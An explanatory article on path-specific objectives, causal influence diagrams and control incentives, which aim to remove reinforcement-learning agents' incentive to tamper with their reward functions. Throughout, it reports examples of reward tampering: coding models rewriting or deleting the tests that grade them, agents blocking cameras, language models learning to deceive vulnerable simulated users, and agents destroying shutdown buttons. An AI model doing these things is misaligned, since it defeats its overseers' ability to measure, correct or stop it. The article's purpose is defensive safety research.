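# Path-specific objectives and stability: removing an agent's incentive to manipulate its reward function

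## Why an agent may gain from changing its own reward function

A path-specific objective scores an artificial agent's actions by counting some of their effects and leaving out others. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives for agents that could raise their score by interfering with something they should leave alone, such as the opinions of the people they serve or the code that computes the score. The objective gives the agent no credit for effects that run through the protected thing, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with it.

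Most work on the subject starts from reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and reward. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A reward function then turns what happened into a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵏ*. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return.

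*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The agent gets a high return by collecting diamonds and keeping rocks out, which is what the designer wanted.

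### Reward tampering

In that picture, the reward function is outside the environment. In practice, it is usually a program running on a computer, and developers often train it on human feedback. The computer and the humans are both part of the environment, and a capable enough agent can affect them.

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Everitt and colleagues define it in terms of conditions the designer assumes, such as that nobody edits the source code and that the agent does not avoid the person who corrects it. The designer hopes that, under these conditions, the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers when it influences the reward function by breaking one of those conditions. A correction from the user also changes the reward function, but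 it is not tampering because it breaks no condition. Exploiting a badly written reward function without changing it is a separate problem, often called gaming.

The second version of the grid world lets the agent tamper with its reward function. Two numbers set the reward for each rock and each diamond in the goal area, and the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on that number's tile. At the start, the numbers wrongly reward rocks. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects the numbers. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect all the rocks and diamonds.

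There are real examples of reward tampering. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that powered it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Language models that write code do something similar when they have access to the tests that grade them. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models with write access to the evaluator replaced its checks with print statements that always pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists modifying and deleting tests as known tricks.

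### How much tampering pays

Suppose the real task gives at most 1 point of reward per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Without changing its reward code, the agent can get a return of at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose the agent can rewrite the code to give 3 points on every step, whatever happens. Its return is then 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. An agent that maximises return will therefore rewrite the code, whatever the task is and however good the agent is at it.

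Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states this formally. Take any finite decision problem, including one where the agent sees only part of the state, and add an action called REWIRE. Once the agent takes it, every later reward is a constant *r̄*, more than twice the largest reward available from real behaviour. REWIRE is then worth *r̄*/(1 − γ), which is more than any course of action without tampering, whatever the agent believes about the hidden state. So the optimal policy takes REWIRE whenever it can. This result would hold with *r̄* only slightly above the best real reward, but Nayebi needs the factor of two for another part of the same proposition, where the agent goes through a catastrophe to reach a state worth *r̄*/2.

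The conclusion also holds fairly well when tampering is harder. In the example above, the agent could earn nothing for 109 steps on its way to the code and still gain by tampering, because 0.99¹⁰⁹ × 300 is just over 100. If it can write in a million points per step instead of 3, it can take up to 1,374 steps to get there. The change doesn't have to be permanent either. If the operators notice and switch the agent off for good, with zero reward from then on, the agent still gains from tampering at 3 points per step as long as they take at least 41 steps to react.

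Subtracting a large penalty for tampering may not stop an agent from changing its reward function, because the penalty is part of the code that the agent rewrites. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a modified reward function might no longer punish the agent for having modified it.

The calculation describes an optimal agent that can rewrite its reward function, but a weak agent may never find out how to do so. Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent gains nothing from rewriting a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. However, the agent could not learn anything from such a reward function.

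### Drawing the problem as a causal diagram

The calculation shows that an agent can gain by tampering with its reward function. A causal influence diagram helps identify which part of the set-up to change. It is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. By convention, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its utility (the quantity it maximises), and circles represent all other variables. An arrow into a decision instead marks information that the agent has when it decides.

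For reward tampering, four nodes are enough:

- *A*, the action
- *S*, the state of the task, such as how many diamonds are in the goal area
- *Z*, the reward function as it stands in the computer
- *R*, the reward, which is the agent's utility

The arrows are *A* → *S*, *A* → *Z*, *S* → *R* and *Z* → *R*, so the action affects the reward along two paths. The intended path is *A* → *S* → *R*, in which the agent moves diamonds and receives reward for them. The other path, *A* → *Z* → *R*, is tampering.

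The arrows show only which variables may depend on which. To calculate anything, one also needs a function for each node that gives its value from its parents' values, plus a random input for whatever the diagram leaves out. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) calls a diagram with these functions and random inputs a structural causal influence model. In a very small example with no randomness, the agent can either "deliver" or "rewrite". Delivering puts one diamond in the goal area and leaves the code alone. Rewriting puts no diamond there and changes the code from "one point per diamond" to "ten points regardless".

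Three pieces of notation turn this into a way of asking what-if questions.

The *do-operation* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what normally determines it. For example, do(*Z* = original) sets *Z* to the original code, even if the agent has just chosen to rewrite that code. Variables upstream of *Z* keep their values, and those downstream are recalculated.

A *potential response* is the value a variable takes after such an intervention, and is written with the intervention as a subscript. $R_{\text{deliver}}$, the reward if the action is "deliver", is 1. $R_{\text{rewrite}}$ is 10, and $Z_{\text{deliver}}$ is the original code.

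A *nested counterfactual* uses one potential response as the intervention in another. $R_{Z_{\text{deliver}}}$ is the reward when the code is what it would have been under "deliver" while everything else follows from what the agent actually did. If the agent chose "rewrite", there is no diamond in the goal area, but the code is the original, so the reward is 0. No single action produces this combination. In a model with randomness, both potential responses use the same random draw, so the comparison concerns a single situation.

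Pearl (2001) developed this construction in *Direct and Indirect Effects* for questions in medicine and law. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering a version that doesn't cause headaches and needs to know whether it would still be effective. To find out, one gives each patient the drug but holds their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. Fixing everyone's aspirin at zero would answer a different question, since some people take aspirin for other reasons.

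In an introductory post on agent incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain nested counterfactuals by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable of interest, while the other affects it in every other way. In the diamond example, the two copies give four possible rewards.

| | Code as under "deliver" | Code as under "rewrite" |
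|---|---|---|
| **Diamonds as under "deliver"** | 1 | 10 |
| **Diamonds as under "rewrite"** | 0 | 10 |

The real agent has only one decision, so it can reach only the top left and bottom right cells. It picks the bottom right.

### Control incentives

We can use this notation to define when an agent has something to gain through a variable. Under an older definition, it does if it would do better when given control of the variable. Carey and colleagues object that this covers too much. A chess program would always have an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even though it has no move that would cause the resignation. Their definition counts only influence that the agent can exert through its own decision.

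Take a model with one decision *A* and total utility *U*, and write $\mathrm{pa}_A$ for what the agent observes when it decides. There is a control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some observation $\mathrm{pa}_A$ of non-zero probability and some alternative action $a$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_a} \mid \mathrm{pa}_A\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}_A\,].$$

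The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects when it behaves optimally. On the left, the agent behaves in the same way, except that *X* takes the value it would have had under the other action. If the two sides differ, some of the agent's utility depends on its influence over *X*. The condition must hold for every optimal policy because, if even one of them does without that influence, the agent can do equally well without using *X* at all. (Later papers, and Carey's own later work, use the longer name "instrumental control incentive".)

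In the diamond example, the only optimal policy is to rewrite the reward function, which earns 10 points. Setting *Z* to its value under "deliver" would reduce the reward to 0, so the agent has a control incentive on the reward function. Setting *S* to its value under "deliver" would put a diamond in the goal area but leave the reward at 10, so the agent has no control incentive on diamonds, even though the task was to deliver them.

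Control incentives are close to intentions but not identical. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable.

Checking the definition directly requires knowing every function in the model, which nobody does for a real system. The diagram alone is enough for a partial check. Carey and colleagues prove that it permits a control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through *X*.

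If no path runs from the decision through *X* to utility, then either no arrows lead from the decision to *X*, so *X* has the same value under every action, or none lead from *X* to utility, so changing *X* does not change utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal whatever functions the model uses. If there is such a path, it is enough to find one model with the incentive, and Carey (2024) builds one in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The only optimal choice is 1, which yields a utility of 1. If *X* instead takes the value it would have had under the choice 0, that 0 is copied down the path and utility is 0.

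If the diagram is correct and has no path through *X*, there is no control incentive on *X*, however capable the agent becomes. A path is weak evidence of an incentive, because it means only that some model with those arrows has one. The diamond example has a path through *S* but no incentive on *S*. Similarly, a cautious modeller might draw *A* → *Z* even if the code were write-protected, in which case there would be no incentive on *Z*.

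The diagram also doesn't show the size or direction of the incentive. If the rewritten code gave a reward of 1.01 instead of 10, the agent would gain only 0.01 over honest work, but the arrows would be the same. If it gave 0.5, the agent would leave the code alone and deliver the diamond. There would still be a control incentive on *Z*, because setting the code to its value under "rewrite" would lower the reward from 1 to 0.5. Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

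All of this depends on the diagram being correct. A missing arrow, such as one from the action to the person who maintains the reward code, can make an unsafe agent look safe. The criterion also covers only a single decision, whereas most agents make many. Farquhar and colleagues handle this by fixing the policy the agent expects to follow later, which leaves one decision to analyse at a time.

### Cutting the path

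Only a missing path guarantees that the agent has no incentive to manipulate its reward function, so designers could try to remove the path through that function. This is hard to do physically, because the code has to run somewhere and an agent that acts in the world may find a way to reach it. But the criterion applies to whatever the agent maximises, which designers can choose. Farquhar and colleagues propose to leave the world as it is and train the agent to maximise the effect of its action on the return, minus whatever part of that effect passes through *Z*. They call *Z* the delicate state, a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

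In the diamond example, this means scoring both actions with the code as it would have been under "deliver", so only the left-hand column of the table counts. Delivering scores 1, rewriting scores 0, and the agent delivers the diamond.

The agent can still affect the reward function. Suppose a third action, "rush", delivers two diamonds but jolts the computer and corrupts the reward code. With the code held at its "deliver" value, rushing scores 2, so the agent rushes. The damage doesn't affect its score, but it still happens. The method therefore needs the reward function to be stable, meaning unlikely to be damaged by actions not aimed at it. Carey regards it as an open question when this holds, both for manipulated user opinions and for the other cases where researchers have proposed the same method.

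## Deciding which part of the environment the agent must not use

Designers have to decide what *Z* contains before they can cut the path through it. Farquhar and colleagues make this decision part of the description of the environment. They start from a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their "delicate MDP" splits the state into a delicate state *z*, which the agent must not use as a means to its goal, and a robust state *s*, which it may use.

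The transition function then gives the next state from *s*, *z* and the action *a*. The reward function gives the reward *r* from the action and from both parts of the state, before and after it:

$$(s, z, a) \mapsto (s', z') \qquad\text{and}\qquad (s, s', z, z', a) \mapsto r.$$

In this general form, each part of the state can affect the other at the next step, and both can affect the reward. This adds routes that the four-node diagram did not have. An agent might change *z* by first changing something in *s*. It might also increase its reward through *z* when *z* has no direct link to the reward, because *z* changes something in *s* that has one.

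A state is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate action can easily harm it.

### States that are hard to reward

Farquhar and colleagues list five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- *Not ordered.* There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, or it may be wrong to write one down. A user's political views are an example.
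- *Vague.* A ranking exists, but the designers may not be able to describe it well. Most people can tell a good working atmosphere from a bad one, for instance, but would struggle to write a formula for it.
- *Unenforceable.* The designers know what to reward but cannot make sure that the agent receives that reward. This is the case for the code that computes it.
- *Illegal.* The law may forbid the reward. An agent that earns money by deliberately moving the market price of an asset may be guilty of market manipulation.
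- *Structural.* The designers may leave something out of the reward because of the agent's role in a larger system. A second agent might rely on the first one's performance score, for example. Judges are in a similar position when they have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

*Not ordered* is perhaps the hardest to fix with a better reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a person a different reward function for each set of preferences they might come to have, and lets the AI system influence which one applies. The same event can then have several scores. Suppose a recommender system turns someone with no interest in chess into an enthusiast. An evening of chess videos might score 1 under their old preferences and 9 under their new ones. Scoring by the new preferences rewards the system for changing them,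 while scoring by the old ones gives little value to a hobby the person now enjoys.

The correct reward code is easy to specify because it is whatever the designers wrote, but an agent that replaces this code also removes any penalty for replacing it. Everitt and colleagues note that this is true even if the reward function takes the agent's whole history into account.

A penalty could work if the old code ran one last time after the change. In the earlier example, honest work was worth 100 and rewriting the code was worth 300. If the old code first subtracts a penalty *P*, rewriting is worth 0.99 × 300 − *P* = 297 − *P*, so any penalty above 197 makes honest work worth more. But if the agent writes in a million points per step instead of 3, the penalty has to be about 99 million. The designers have to set the penalty before they know what number the agent will choose.

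### States that are easy to manipulate

The claim that deliberate action can harm a state requires a definition of "deliberate". Farquhar and colleagues count an agent's influence on a state as deliberate if the agent has a control incentive on that state. This definition does not depend on how the agent works internally.

The paper compares manipulability with a lack of security in computing. Some programs make users type out the name of a folder before deleting it. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the files. The method is meant for states that, like the folder, withstand accidents better than deliberate attacks. Stability is the separate condition that these states do withstand accidents.

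Human opinions look manipulable. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence about what such training encourages than about how easily real people are manipulated.

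### Why it isn't enough to leave *Z* out of the reward

Leaving *Z* out of the reward function doesn't stop the agent from using *Z*, as Farquhar and colleagues show with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives too late and gets a reward of 1. The short path would get it there in time, for a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river, even though the push earns nothing in itself.

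Let *Z* be the person's position. We can write the reward in terms of the ice cream's condition when the agent arrives, so that *Z* doesn't appear in the formula. The agent still does best by pushing the person on the first step and taking the short path on the second, which earns 0 + 10 = 10 instead of 1. With a discount factor γ, pushing earns 10γ instead of 1, so it is better whenever γ is greater than 0.1. Leaving *Z* out of the formula removes the arrow *Z* → *R*, but the agent can still increase its reward through *A* → *Z* → *S* → *R*.

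In this case, a penalty of 11 for pushing would solve the problem, since pushing would then earn −1 in total. That works because everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is bad. The method is meant for cases where nobody can write such a penalty.

With reward code, the designers can't even remove the direct arrow, because every reward has to pass through the code. There may also be an indirect route. Researchers studying reward tampering often assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail if others can inspect the reward function. The agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate, and it could gain from their response even if a protected copy of the original code computed its score.

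### Where the reward process begins and ends

The reward usually depends on much more than the single program that the term "reward function" suggests. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is concerned with whatever process produces the inputs to the learning algorithm. A useful test for each component is whether changing it could raise the agent's reward without the agent doing the task any better.

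**Stored values.** The parameters of the reward function and the place where its output is stored both pass this test. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the reward reaches the agent only through physical objects. Two blocks store a number as the distance between them along one axis, and the agent can move the blocks. An agent trained on this reward went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect. It never changed the function that calculated the reward, but corrupting the output at every step has the same effect as corrupting the function if the learner receives the same numbers. So *Z* has to cover everything from the parameters to the point where the learner reads the result.

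**Inputs and sensors.** A self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version of the rocks-and-diamonds world in which the reward function sees only four tiles near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Without changing the reward code, it gets the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area.

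Everitt and colleagues use a separate variable in *Z* for the relationship between the camera image and the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. Putting the whole image in *Z* would be a mistake, because the reward function also depends on the image to detect real diamonds. Some variation in the relationship is harmless, as when the agent turns its head. The relationship has to be with the relevant features rather than the whole state of the world, because a camera with a photograph in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it but no longer shows where the diamonds are.

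An agent can have an incentive to tamper with a sensor even if the sensor doesn't measure the reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used a grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole.

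An agent that learns from its user's ratings could encourage the user to depend on addictive games, because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. That is a reason to put the user's preferences in *Z*. It is harder to decide where the user's beliefs belong, because the agent's work should affect what the user believes about that work. Putting all of the user's beliefs in *Z* would remove the agent's credit for good work along with its incentive to deceive.

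**Automated grading.** When someone else supplies the tests for a piece of code, the designers can put the whole test suite in *Z*. Choosing *Z* is harder when the agent writes the tests. In a second experiment in *MONA*, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, and its code did badly on better tests it had not seen.

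Here the tests are both the agent's work and part of its reward function. Designers could reward the agent for the quality of its tests but use other tests to score its code. Even then, the agent might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Such code doesn't change the reward process, so no choice of *Z* would prevent it.

### Drawing the line too narrowly or too widely

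Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages an economy and gets its reward from a combination of indicators, including unemployment. If *Z* contains only the program that combines the indicators, the agent can still gain by changing how surveys count the unemployed. If *Z* also contains the number of people out of work, the agent gets no credit for creating jobs. *Z* should therefore include the survey methods but leave the jobs themselves in *S*.

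It is harder to decide what the agent must not use when the task involves talking to the people who give the feedback. Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be harder to avoid in such tasks than in tasks that involve moving objects around. When the aim is to prevent deliberate influence, ruling out too much of the environment can make the task impossible. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested a game in which one player sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The sender earns points only through the other player's bet. Usually it does best if the bet is right, but one time in ten it earns more from a particular wrong bet. To prevent lying, Sahbane and colleagues removed the signal's effect on the bet from the sender's objective. All signals were then equally good for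 the sender, so it didn't learn any way of signalling, including telling the truth.

Sometimes no choice of variables will separate honest influence from manipulation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a human who can override an agent and decides whether to do so by observing its conduct. The agent can make an override less likely by behaving well or by tampering with what the human sees. Both routes pass through the human's observation, so the path criterion allows a control incentive on it in either case. To tell them apart, one has to remove the route through the agent's actual conduct. If the agent would still gain by changing the observation, it has an incentive to manipulate. Designers therefore need to choose which arrows to cut as well as which variables to protect.

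### Modelling choices and moral choices

In their paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues admit that choosing the variables is difficult in real settings, where it is "unclear how to carve up reality". They add that the designers need to observe the delicate state at least partly, which can be hard for something like a belief. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that an ordinary MDP does not settle whether an action tampers with the reward function, because that depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function.

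Whether the diagram allows a control incentive also depends on how much of the system is called the agent. Carey gives the example of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system is the agent and reward is its utility, the diagram allows a control incentive on the next state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the next state is a side effect and the incentive disappears from the diagram. The physical system and any harm it does are the same in both cases.

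Farquhar and colleagues also call the choice of what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In their recommender example, they treat users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as robust, on the grounds that a platform may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. Someone who worries about compulsive use might put loyalty in *Z* as well.

Calling opinions delicate also means that the agent has no reason to protect them. Carey considers a platform on which political content creators are drawing users into extremism. To make the recommender counteract this, its designers would have to include users' opinions in its objective and specify a baseline that those opinions should stay close to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a person's preferences can change, both in total and in any single step. That would allow some influence, since preferences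 change naturally, but someone still has to set the two limits, and the appropriate baseline for measuring change depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

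## Defining an objective that ignores chosen causal paths

Once the designers have chosen *Z*, they need a way to score actions that ignores their effects on *Z*. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) proposed a formula for this, based on an idea of Chris Olah's. In Taylor's main example, an AI system maximises its reward signal but ignores any effect it has on the program that computes the signal.

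### Splitting the action into two copies

Like the nested counterfactuals described earlier, the formula uses two copies of the agent's action: *A* affects only the protected variable, and *A′* affects everything else. The agent draws *A* from a probability distribution *d* and *A′* from a distribution *d′*. If *C* is the outcome and *U*(*C*) is its utility, the score of *d′* is

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad\text{where}\quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; Z \sim P(Z \mid \mathrm{do}(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid \mathrm{do}(A'), \mathrm{do}(Z)).$$

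The real agent has only one action, so the two distributions have to match in the end. Taylor calls *d* optimal if no other distribution *d′* scores higher than *d* when *Z* is held fixed at what *d* produces. Taylor shows that such a distribution always exists and that a program for finding Nash equilibria can compute it.

Taylor illustrates the rule with an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If someone does, its utility depends on how readily it shuts down. The agent has four possible actions:

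| Action | State of the button afterwards | Score with *Z* = unpressed | Score with *Z* = pressed | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Unpressed | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed (by the operators) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and making 10 paperclips would have scored more. If it makes 10 paperclips, the operators press the button, and shutting down would have scored more. The only solution is to choose each action with probability one half. The operators then press the button half the time, so both actions score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

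The agent now leaves the button alone, as intended. However, its actual utility is always 0, because it either shuts down when nobody asked it to or makes paperclips when the operators want it to stop.

A commenter gave a simpler example of the same problem. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and an antagonist sees the output and copies it. The agent earns 1 point if the two numbers differ, so it never earns anything. Under Taylor's rule, the agent should output 0 or 1 with equal probability. The modified objective gives this policy a score of 0.5, even though the policy earns nothing, because the formula treats the antagonist's number as independent of the agent's choice.

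Letting the agent observe the button only partly solves this. In a ten-step version of the game, the operators press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, and the agent can see them do it. If they press it, the agent's utility is the number of steps it spends shut down. Taylor suggested the agent could randomise between stopping after seven paperclips and stopping after eight. Commenters found that it would score more by making eight, checking the button, and making two more only if nobody had pressed it. In their solution, the agent starts work with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately. This policy scores about 5.6 under the modified objective, but its actual expected utility is only about 1.1.

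Taylor's rule can also have several solutions, some of which involve tampering. In the earlier diamond example, delivering satisfies the rule because it scores 1 under the original code, while rewriting scores 0. But rewriting also satisfies the rule. The rewritten code gives 10 points whatever the agent does, so delivering would score 10 too, and an agent that always tampers has no reason to stop. This solution is fragile, since delivering scores strictly higher if there is any chance that the agent leaves the code alone.

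### Using a separate action to set *Z*

Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested determining *Z* from a second distribution over actions, which the agent does not optimise. Given background evidence *e*, an ordinary agent weights each value of *Z* by its probability under the action, *P*(*z* | *a*, *e*). Armstrong replaces this with *P*(*z* | *e*), so the agent maximises

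$$\sum_{z,c} P(z \mid e)\, P(c \mid z, a, e)\, u(c).$$

This cuts the arrow from the action to *Z*. In the diamond example, if the second distribution always delivers, rewriting scores 0 and is no longer a solution.

But the second distribution may be a poor guide to what actually happens. One reply to Armstrong considers a distribution that picks actions at random. Random actions might never lead anyone to press the shutdown button, so the agent would be sure that the button was unpressed and wouldn't check it. Another option discussed was to update *P*(*z* | *e*) as the agent acts and observes more. The concern was that the agent might modify itself to stop the updating, since at any given time it treats *Z* as independent of its actions.

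A comment posted three years later described a way to exploit the formula. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges to press the button if it loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the agent wins. If *P*(*z* | *e*) gives the button a 90% chance of being unpressed, the formula values the plan as if the agent had a 90% chance of winning.

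This works because *P*(*c* | *z*, *a*, *e*) conditions on the state of the button, so that state counts as evidence about the lottery. Taylor's formula uses do(*Z*) instead. Setting the button to "unpressed" gives the agent no evidence about whether it won, so its chance of having won stays at one in a million.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use interventions in this way for the shutdown problem and call the method causal indifference. Let *H* be the human's instruction, with *H* = 0 for "shut down" and *H* = 1 for "continue". The agent maximises

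$$\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is its normal reward and $R^S$ is a reward for shutting down. The agent gains nothing by influencing the instruction, but it has to prepare for both possibilities. For example, it has a reason not to build subagents that would keep running after a shutdown. However, Carey and Everitt point out that it has no incentive to keep the human properly informed, so the human may give the wrong instruction.

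Another weakness of Taylor's formula is that it ignores evidence about *Z*. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss, and someone presses the button only if the coin lands heads. The agent earns 3 points for making a paperclip if the button is pressed and 2 points for making a staple if it is not. It should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5 points. But the formula draws *Z* separately from the coin, which gives the button a 50% chance of being pressed on both heads and tails. The agent therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5 points.

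A nested counterfactual avoids this problem because both copies of the action share the same random draw, so if the coin lands heads for one copy, it lands heads for the other.

### Effects along chosen paths

Pearl uses nested counterfactuals to define the effect of changing a variable *X* from a reference value *x*\* to a new value *x*. If *Z* lies between *X* and an outcome *Y*, the natural direct effect is

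$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x, Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The first term changes *X* but keeps *Z* at the value it would have had under *x*\*. The natural indirect effect instead keeps *X* at *x*\* and gives *Z* the value it would have had under *x*.

In the diamond example, if delivering is the reference, the direct effect of rewriting is 0 − 1 = −1, because the agent leaves the diamond behind and gets no reward from the original code. The indirect effect is 10 − 1 = 9, the gain from the new code with the diamond still delivered. The total effect is also 10 − 1 = 9.

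So the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total. Pearl shows that they are guaranteed to do so only in linear models. If designers defined the objective as the total effect minus the indirect effect, rewriting would score 0. Delivering is the reference action, so it also scores 0, and the agent would be indifferent between the two. If designers used the direct effect instead, rewriting would score −1 and the agent would deliver.

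In a larger diagram, the same variable may lie on both a permitted path and a forbidden one. Holding it fixed would then block both. Pearl's solution is to switch off arrows instead of fixing variables:

1. Choose the set of arrows *g* that may carry the effect.
2. Calculate the value of every variable under *x*\*.
3. Change the function for each variable so that it uses a parent's current value if the connecting arrow is in *g*, and the parent's value under *x*\* if it is not.
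4. Change *X* from *x*\* to *x* in this modified model. The resulting change in *Y* is the path-specific effect.

For example, take the equations *z* = 1 + *x*, *w* = *z* + 3*x* and *y* = *zw*, and let *x* change from 0 to 1. At *x* = 0, both *z* and *w* are 1, so *y* is 1. At *x* = 1, *z* is 2 and *w* is 5, so *y* is 10, and the total effect is 9.

Now suppose we want only the effect along *X* → *Z* → *W* → *Y*. The new value of *x* raises *z* to 2. The equation for *w* uses this new *z* but the old *x*, which gives 2 + 0 = 2. The equation for *y* uses the new *w* but the old *z*, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. The path-specific effect is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. No intervention on *Z* alone could reproduce this, because *Z* takes its new value along the arrow to *W* and its old value along the arrow to *Y*.

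### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn Pearl's effect into something an agent can maximise. For an action at time *t*, the designers specify three things:

- *G′*, the part of the diagram that may carry the effect
- *ā*, a default action to compare with
- *π*, the policy that the agent currently expects to follow at later steps

The path-specific objective for an action *a* is then the path-specific effect of taking *a* instead of *ā* on the total return $\mathcal{U}$:

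$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \epsilon).$$

Here SE stands for Pearl's path-specific effect, and *ε* is the random draw, which both actions share.

To protect the delicate state *Z*, *G′* omits every arrow into *Z* from the action or the robust state *S*, at the current step and all later ones. It omits the arrows from *S* because the agent could otherwise change *Z* through *S*. It keeps the arrows out of *Z*, so *Z* can still affect the task and the reward.

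Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to something much simpler. Up to a constant, it equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}(\epsilon),$$

which is the return the agent would get from *a* if the delicate state took the values it would have had under *ā*.

The equivalence follows from Pearl's construction. At the next step, *Z* depends on the current action and on both parts of the current state. The modified model cuts the arrow from the action and uses the default action instead, so *Z* takes its default value. One step later, the previous value of *Z* is already the default, and the model replaces the action and the robust state with their values under the default. *Z* therefore keeps its default value at every later step. The other functions are unchanged, so everything else responds to the agent's real choice. The path-specific effect is the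 return in this model minus the return under *ā*. The return under *ā* is the same whatever the agent does, so dropping it doesn't change which action is best.

The agent therefore also has no control incentive on *Z*. Any path from the action through a later delicate state would have to enter *Z* from the action or from *S*, and all of those arrows are gone, so the path criterion rules out a control incentive. Carey and colleagues give another way to see this. There is a control incentive on a variable when the decision has a non-zero natural indirect effect on utility through it under every optimal policy. In the modified model, the indirect effect through *Z* is always zero.

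The proof uses the incentives in the modified diagram because the agent maximises its return in that diagram. Carey describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. In the real world the arrows into *Z* still exist, so the agent can still harm *Z* by accident, as "rush" did in the diamond example.

The proof also does not guarantee that the agent will do well in the real world. Suppose the default action is 0 in the example with the antagonist who copies the agent's number. The objective is calculated as if the antagonist will choose 0, so the agent chooses 1 and scores a full point under the objective. But the antagonist actually copies the 1, and the agent gets nothing.

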